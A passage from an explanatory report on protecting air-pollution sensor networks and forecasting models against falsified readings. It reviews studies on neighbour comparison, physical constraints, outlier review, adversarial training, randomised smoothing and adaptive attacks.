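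In simulations with 25 sensors, the result depended on mutual information, a measure of how much the other sensors reveal about the compromised one. The test succeeded only if it detected the attack and identified the compromised sensor. Precision is the share of its warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of attacks for which it succeeded.

| Mutual information | Precision | Recall |
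|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

A method that examined each sensor separately detected no attacks at any level. Sensors that are far apart or measure unrelated gases would be near the bottom of the table, where even the new test missed most attacks.

The team then tried the test on real data, including readings from gas sensors in a home. When they shuffled the readings in time, the best version detected every attack, and 98% of its warnings were correct. With the readings in their real order, it detected fewer than 5% of the attacks, and only 22% of its warnings were correct. A simpler version reported an attack every time, even when there was none. These versions failed because natural changes in the readings either looked like attacks or forced the threshold so high that attacks went unnoticed. Outdoor pollution also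 changes with the weather, traffic and season, so the results in real order better indicate how the test would perform outdoors.

Kulinski and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could not see the other sensors' readings. A public pollution map shows current readings to everyone, so an attacker could use them to choose a false value consistent with them.

### Adding a physical law

Physical laws can also constrain readings in places without sensors. The clearest recent test concerns people rather than pollution. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, used six years of data from pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Only 1.18% of the city's walkable street segments have a counter. But people who enter a junction must also leave it, apart from those who go into or come out of buildings, stations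 and car parks. The detector calculates

z = (mismatch between counts and predictions)² + λ × (violation of the junction rule)²

and raises an alarm when z is too high. The weight λ sets the importance of the junction rule.

The attacker had white-box knowledge and optimised the false counts against this detector. The junction rule reduced the largest error the attacker could cause without an alarm by 54% when one counter was false, but by only 19% when the attacker controlled a third of the counters. When the team replaced the street map with a network based only on distance, the benefit fell to 9%. This shows that most of the protection came from the physical rule, not just from comparing nearby counters.

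Air pollution has no equally simple rule. Mass is conserved, but an operator could use that fact only by knowing the wind, the emissions, the chemical reactions and how much pollution settles on the ground. Each unknown weakens the constraint. In the GenCast study, the changes to weather data that escaped detection were also smaller than the normal errors. Water in a pipe is easier to account for, but *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports simulations in which mass-balance checks exposed crude falsification but missed coordinated changes to linked meters.

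### A hazard-warning study that did not test false gas readings

In *Explainable AI for Securing Perception-Layer Sensor Data*, Al-Jadir, García-Magariño and Lacuesta Gilaberte (2026) present a defence for a system that warns people of environmental hazards. They built a prototype with gas, light, sound, temperature and humidity sensors, and list spoofing and data injection among the attacks their method detects. However, their experiments used recorded network traffic from a public dataset, not readings from the prototype.

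The detector compares each group of ten data packets with a normal group. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two series in time to find their best match. A classifier made of many decision trees then uses the remaining mismatch, along with other features, to decide whether the traffic is an attack. The F1 scores were:

| Attack | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Interception of messages | 0.995 |
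| Flooding with traffic (two types) | 0.999 and 1.000 |
| Ransomware | 0.969 |
| Malicious database commands | 0.918 |

The time-warping comparison alone scored only about 0.5 on each attack, so the system needed the classifier. The team also checked whether the system's explanations emphasised the network features an expert would expect for each attack. For interception, the rank correlation between the explanations and the expert's expectations was 0.70.

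These are good results for detecting network intrusions, but they are little evidence that the detector would catch false pollution readings. The paper gives no separate score for spoofing or data injection. A sensor whose gas cell was heated by a laser would send normal packets containing a wrong reading, and a detector trained on packet features would be unlikely to flag them. The attacks were also fixed recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the detector. Al-Jadir and colleagues leave comparisons between sensors, and adaptation to new attacks, to future work.

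### When the outlier is a real leak

The main weakness of all these checks is that pollution is often local. If a tank leaks beside one of the five sensors, that sensor may correctly read 200 while the others read 40. The median would still be about 40, and a system that discards outliers would discard the only evidence of the leak. An attacker could also hide the leak by making that sensor report 40, matching its neighbours. Comparing sensors works best when pollution covers a wide area, and a leak at a single factory may not spread that far.

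The best evidence on this trade-off comes from *A tuneable framework for outlier detection in PM2.5 air sensor networks* (Illson and Barkjohn, 2026). Its main rule flags a device only if the device's neighbours mostly report one air quality category, few of them share the device's category, and the device's category is far from the neighbours' average. The rule therefore usually flags nothing when smoke starts to arrive and neighbours report different categories. Illson and Barkjohn applied this rule and a machine-learning model to nine months of data from 19,562 devices in the United States and Canada, then examined 465 flagged episodes by hand. The table shows the rule's results.

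| Consecutive hours flagged | Episodes checked | Local event | Faulty device | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 17 | 76% | 12% | 6% |
| 7–12 | 34 | 38% | 44% | 15% |
| 13–16 | 39 | 26% | 64% | 0% |
| 17–24 | 36 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| More than 24 | 41 | 2% | 98% | 0% |

In the remaining cases, the cause was unclear. "Local event" includes bonfires and nearby industrial emissions, but also debris in a sensor or an owner moving it indoors, so the table doesn't show how many flagged readings were real outdoor pollution. Illson and Barkjohn also judged the episodes from charts, maps and satellite data, without visiting the devices.

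When smoke affected only part of a local network, half of the 32 episodes the rule flagged came from devices that were working normally, compared with about 15% when smoke covered the whole area or was absent. During a fire near Port Alberni in British Columbia, the rule flagged a working sensor for two hours because smoke had come down to the ground where the sensor stood. The rule could easily flag a working sensor near a gas leak for the same reason.

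Illson and Barkjohn suggest adjusting the rule to its purpose. For regional health advice, an operator could remove devices flagged for more than three hours. For neighbourhood monitoring, it could wait 12 hours, when most flagged devices are faulty. Waiting would keep the readings from a short release, but a leak that lasted for days could look like a broken device. Variation in the readings may help to tell them apart. Faulty devices often reported nearly constant values, whereas readings during local events varied much more, as they probably would if the wind blew a plume towards a sensor and then away.

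The study simulated faults but not attacks. An attacker who knew the rule could choose a false value closer to the average of the neighbouring sensors, or attack when smoke made those sensors' readings differ.

### Ways to tell a leak from a lie

Wind data could help distinguish a leak from a faulty sensor. If a sensor reads high only when the wind blows from a factory, a leak is the more likely explanation, and low readings from sensors upwind should not count against it. No published test appears to show how well this works against deliberate falsification. The nearest evidence concerns terrain. Illson and Barkjohn describe a sensor in a valley that their rule often flagged in winter, because wood smoke collected in the next valley, where most of its neighbours were. When they linked sensors along gentle slopes instead of in straight lines, the number of neighbours fell from 16 to one and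 the false flags stopped. They still used straight-line distance in the main study because it was simpler. This is only one example, and a sensor with one neighbour has little protection against an attacker.

A reference instrument beside the sensor is a stronger check, because both would measure the same leak. Oregon's environmental regulator aims for the sensors it developed to read within 20% of official instruments and provide at least 75% of the expected data. Staff review the paired sensors inside each device every month and check each site every three months. The target would not exclude a real leak that both instruments measured, but it would allow some manipulated readings too. If the true level is 40 µg/m³, a sensor could report 32 and still meet the target, and an alarm set at 35 would not go off. EPA's comparison of the two counters inside each PurpleAir sensor also keeps readings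 of local pollution, but it cannot detect that the air reaching both counters has been filtered.

An operator should give these reference instruments more weight than a simple vote would. During a dust storm in St Louis, official monitors correctly reported high PM2.5, while readings from the many PurpleAir sensors around them stayed low. The PurpleAir sensors use optical counters that measure coarse particles poorly, so a majority vote would have rejected the official readings.

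Agencies can also send someone to check a reading on site. US agencies can borrow temporary monitors for smoke events, and a vehicle with a sensor could drive past a suspected leak. Little evidence exists on how often such visits show whether a reading was right. The taxi-mounted sensors described earlier had a margin of error of ±15 µg/m³, so one pass could confirm a plume that added 100 µg/m³ but not one that added 10. A visit the next morning would also miss a release that ended overnight.

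Operators have good reasons to keep removing outliers from their averages. *Improving Data Quality of Low Cost Light Scattering PM Sensors* reports that combining outlier removal with redundant sensors, filtering and calibration reduced errors and improved agreement with an official reference. But operators can leave an outlier out of an average without deleting it. *Anomaly Detection*, an online guide, describes an air-quality system that uses outliers to look for emissions, rank devices by reliability and find sensors in unsuitable places.

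The number of cases to review may be manageable. Illson and Barkjohn's rule flagged 6,900 episodes across the United States and Canada in nine months, of which 3,075, or about 11 a day, lasted at least three hours. Reviewing only these longer episodes would cut the number of reviews by more than half, but it would delay the response to a real leak by three hours and exclude any release that ended sooner.

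## Training models to resist manipulated inputs

Comparing a reading with its neighbours limits how far an attacker can change it, but smaller changes still reach the model. In adversarial training, engineers train a model on manipulated inputs to make its output less sensitive to such changes. Most tests of this method have used image, electricity or traffic data. No one appears to have published a test of it on a pollution-forecasting model under attack.

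### Training on the worst permitted input

Mądry and colleagues expressed adversarial training in 2017 as a minimum-maximum problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifts of up to 1 µg/m³ per reading, and δ is one of those changes. E is the average over the training data. As before, θ is the model's parameters, x the input, y the correct output and L the loss.

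The inner step, the maximum, is an attack that searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, usually with PGD. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that manipulated input, with y still as the correct answer. Each adjustment can change which input is worst, so training repeats both steps many times.

For a linear forecaster judged by its absolute error, the inner step needs no search because the worst change adds ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error. In the 24-reading forecaster, with weights of +0.05 or −0.05, that sum is 1.2. Suppose this forecaster has an average error of 4.0 µg/m³, and another with smaller weights has an average error of 4.5 µg/m³ but a sum of 0.5.

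| Model | Error with no attack | Worst error, ε = 0.5 | Worst error, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger weights | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Smaller weights | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5.0 |

Ordinary training would produce the larger weights, and so would adversarial training with a budget of 0.5. With a budget of 1, adversarial training would produce the smaller weights, which have a higher error on clean data.

PGD may not find the worst input for a neural network, so good results in training don't guarantee that the model will resist every attack. Mądry and colleagues' best models were over 89% accurate on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% accurate on small colour photographs. The networks also had to be much larger than networks for clean images alone, which could be a problem for models that run on a sensor or satellite.

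### A river-flow forecaster that improved for another reason

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, applied adversarial training to a forecaster called Spacetime. Spacetime is a state-space model, which summarises past readings in a set of numbers, the state, and updates them at every step. They required the attacker to evade a detector instead of limiting the size of the attacker's changes. They argue that the risk of discovery constrains real attackers more than an arbitrary size limit does.

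Anand and Pappas tried two detectors. One was an autoencoder, as in the water studies. The other raised an alarm when readings and forecasts differed too much. For their main dataset, one customer's hourly electricity use, they set the autoencoder to cause four or five false alarms a month and the other detector two or three a year. The attack followed the model's gradient in small steps and stopped before the alarm would sound. They then fine-tuned the forecaster, training it further on attacked inputs paired with the correct outcomes.

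They also tested three other datasets with the autoencoder. The table shows the average error before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Clean data: before / after | Under attack: before / after | Error added by the attack: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 10.62 / 7.35 | 12.06 / 10.10 | 1.44 / 2.75 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 / 0.0127 | 0.0692 / 0.0655 | 0.0572 / 0.0528 |
| US births | 379.1 / 366.1 | 380.3 / 367.2 | 1.2 / 1.1 |

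On river flow, the error under attack fell by 16%, but the error on clean data fell by 31%. An attack of the same size added almost twice as much error after fine-tuning as before. The model therefore forecast more accurately but did not become more resistant to attack. Anand and Pappas attribute such gains on clean data to less overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that do not recur. They report no comparison with a model fine-tuned for equally long on clean data, so it is unclear whether the attacked inputs helped at all.

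On the traffic data, fine-tuning cut the error added by the attack by about 8%, but the error on clean data rose by about 6%. The attack still raised the error to five times its normal level. On the births data, the attack had almost no effect even before fine-tuning.

Each result comes from only 50 samples, and none of the datasets contains pollution measurements. The river flow data comes closest, since the model of 482 river basins relied heavily on runoff.

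The paper also claims an improvement of up to 10%, which comes from the electricity data. This figure compares training against a detector (the autoencoder) with training against a size limit, after dividing each error by the size of the attack. Without that division, the model trained against the autoencoder had the larger error under attack (225 compared with 154) because its attacker made larger changes.

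A state-space model's design affects whether a disturbance in its input grows or fades. If the model multiplies an old disturbance by 1.05 at every step, the disturbance is 60 times as large after 84 steps, the length of the input in these tests. With a factor of 0.95, almost nothing remains. An operator could check for this instability without simulating an attack.

### An attack that needs no copy of the model

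Anand and Pappas also built attacks without using the forecaster. These multiply all recent readings by the same factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the detector's threshold. Suppose PM2.5 will reach 40 µg/m³ and the detector flags errors above 10. An attacker who multiplies every reading by 0.775 lowers an accurate forecast to about 31. The error is 9, so the detector doesn't flag it, and a pollution alarm set at 35 doesn't go off.

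This works because a good forecaster's output rises and falls roughly in proportion to its input. The attacker doesn't need gradients but must know the detector's threshold and the true future values. A real attacker would have to estimate the future values, perhaps from a public forecast.

The scaling attack caused an average error of 0.261 in the original traffic model, compared with 0.069 for PGD. On river flow, the errors were 12.43 for the scaling attack and 8.89 for PGD. The river comparison is hard to interpret because the PGD error is lower than the 10.62 reported for the original model with no attack.

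Anand and Pappas did not try the scaling attack on the fine-tuned models. Adversarial training probably couldn't help much against it, because a model that receives only the readings may be unable to distinguish a series in which every reading is 22.5% too low from one recorded on a cleaner day. The Chinese cities that hid about a third of their PM10 pose the same problem for any model trained only on their own reports. That model would need other information, such as satellite data or readings from stations the cities did not control.

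### Earlier results from electricity and hard disks

Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, reported much larger improvements. They used LSTMs to forecast a household's daily electricity use and the remaining life of computer hard disks. They attacked both models with FGSM and the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does. On average, the attacks more than tripled the error.

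Krishan and colleagues tested two defences, one that adds attacked examples to the training data and one that disturbs the network's internal gradients during training. The first worked better, and they report that it reduced the error by 72.41% for electricity data and 94.81% for hard disk data.

Those percentages appear to compare the original model's error under attack with the defended model's error on clean data. For electricity, the original model's average error under the iterative attack was 0.291. The defended model's error was 0.080 on clean data, which gives the 72.41%, but 0.095 on attacked data, a reduction of about 67%. For hard disks, the choice of data makes little difference because the defended model did almost equally well on both. However, error on clean data also fell from 0.072 with the original model to 0.013 with the defended one, so much of the gain may again reflect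 better forecasting in general.

The paper does not report that the team computed new attacks against the defended models. If they reused attacks designed for the original models, the results show only that the defended models resist those attacks.

### Guarantees from random noise

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter a model's decision. The usual method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that this works because a small change to the input barely shifts the whole collection of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much.

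The guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 and *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) restates, holds for any change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and pB is the highest plausible share for any other answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

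Suppose a smog alarm adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 µg/m³ to each of 24 readings, and "alarm" gets 97.7% of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is then about 2 for "alarm" and −2 for "no alarm", so R is about 4. This limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The decision would therefore stay the same if an attacker changed one reading by just under 4 µg/m³, or all 24 by 0.8. Changing every reading by 1 would give a total of 4.9, which is outside the guarantee.

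*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026), the closest work to pollution forecasting, applies smoothing to anomaly detectors. One of its datasets has nine channels of water data, and 1.05% of the test readings are anomalies. As in the hazard-warning study, the guarantee is stated in terms of the dynamic time warping distance between the original and altered series. The researchers ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of each input and compared the median anomaly score with the alarm threshold. The table shows the results for the water data.

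| Detector | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing | Share of inputs with a guarantee | Average certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUTA | 0.515 | 0.598 | 95.2% | 0.070 |
| TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99.1% | 0.120 |
| DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |

The high shares of guaranteed inputs are weak evidence of safety, because a certificate guarantees only that a decision will not change, even if it is wrong. A detector that never raised an alarm could have a guarantee for every input and still miss every anomaly. Smoothing also made the best of the three detectors much worse.

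The certified distances are also small. If the readings were standardised, as is common, a distance of 0.07 would cover changing one reading by at most 7% of its standard deviation, or 0.7 µg/m³ for PM2.5 readings with a standard deviation of 10 µg/m³.

Smoothing may help even against attacks beyond the certified distance. When the team attacked COUTA on the water data with a budget of 1.0, its F1 score fell to 0.240 without a defence but was 0.525 with smoothing. That budget was about 14 times the average certified distance, so the test doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks of that size.

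The 2026 thesis *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* comes closer to pollution sensing. It uses smoothing to identify volatile organic compounds, a group of gases that includes many air pollutants, from the radiation they absorb. On 36 laboratory spectra, smoothing reduced errors from 18 to one. But the noisy copies also simulated the effects of changing pressure, and the standard guarantee covers only bell-curve noise. The thesis also prints the formula for certified distance with σ² in place of σ/2, which makes its results hard to compare with others.

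Forecasts need a different guarantee because the model outputs a number, not a class chosen by vote. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) derive a guarantee that the smoothed prediction stays within a chosen margin, but they tested it on estimating how far images of handwritten digits had been rotated. *TrajRS* (2026) certifies predictions of where pedestrians will walk. No one appears to have certified a forecast of air or water quality.

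### How strong an attack to prepare for

Adversarial training requires the defender to guess what the attacker can do. In the hard-disk tests, Krishan and colleagues trained one model by disturbing its gradients with a strength of 7. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 3, its error was 0.142, compared with 0.124 for an undefended model, so training for the wrong attack was worse than not defending the model at all.

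When defenders have to guess how strong an attack will be, it may be safer to guess too high than too low. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023), a model of electricity demand trained against a stronger attack sometimes resisted a weaker one better than a model trained specifically for it, but lost more accuracy on clean data. Defenders can also check their guess by testing several strengths. *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (2023) tested four, and its method beat five others at all of them. At the greatest strength, its advantage was 14% on one dataset but only 3% on another.

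### Lost accuracy and missed peaks

The loss of accuracy on clean data is often modest. In the electricity-demand study it was about 1%, while errors under attack generally fell by more than half. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* also found a loss when it trained a model of wind power across Germany to resist PGD, and some targeted attacks still succeeded. Accuracy can also improve, as it did in the river-flow and births results, at least when the original model has room for improvement. The training also takes extra computation, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues note that time-series defences often trade computation off against robustness and accuracy.

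Training a model to resist manipulated inputs could reduce its accuracy only slightly on average but seriously during pollution peaks. For example, a model that has learned to ignore sudden jumps in the readings will resist false values but may miss the arrival of smoke.

*Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting* (2021) is the nearest evidence, though it used adversarial training to make forecasts less overconfident rather than to defend them against attacks. The training improved predictions of particle levels more than predictions of whether those levels would exceed a threshold. This is only weak evidence that training a model to resist attacks could make it miss pollution peaks, because the study did not test for that effect.

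Adversarial training need not teach a model to ignore pollution peaks. When the training data includes real peaks with readings lowered as an attacker would lower them, each is still labeled with the true high value, so the model learns to keep warning. But the model needs enough of these examples, and if only 1% of hours exceed the limit, a year of data contains about 88 of them, many from the same few episodes. An agency could give those hours more weight in training, though this might cause more false alarms.

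### Attacks designed for the defence

Image researchers learned years ago that a defence can stop every known attack and fail against the next one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes success against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient, because a defence may only make the gradient hard to use, as probably happened with TimeMoE. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences, even though their developers had attempted adaptive tests.

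Recent work on environmental systems has not always followed this advice. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) altered recorded attacks on the SWaT water plant to create 112,480 training examples. Detectors trained on these examples reached 95% accuracy on the original recordings, but a detector that labelled everything "normal" would have scored 88%. The training examples were also variations of the test data, and the recorded attacks could not adapt to the new detectors.

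Certificates are the strongest defense against adaptive attackers because they cover every attack within the certified distance, including ones not yet invented. But *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and the small certified distances on the water data are one reason for caution.

Adversarial training does not address filtering the air that reaches a sensor. A factory manager would probably do this rather than design an attack around a particular defence.

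If an agency wants protection against skilled attackers, it should try several adaptive attacks and record the worst result for each input. Suppose a forecaster correctly raises 100 alarms. One attack hides 30 of them, and another hides a different 30. Each attack has a success rate of 30% on its own, but an attacker who can choose the better attack for each input hides 60 alarms.
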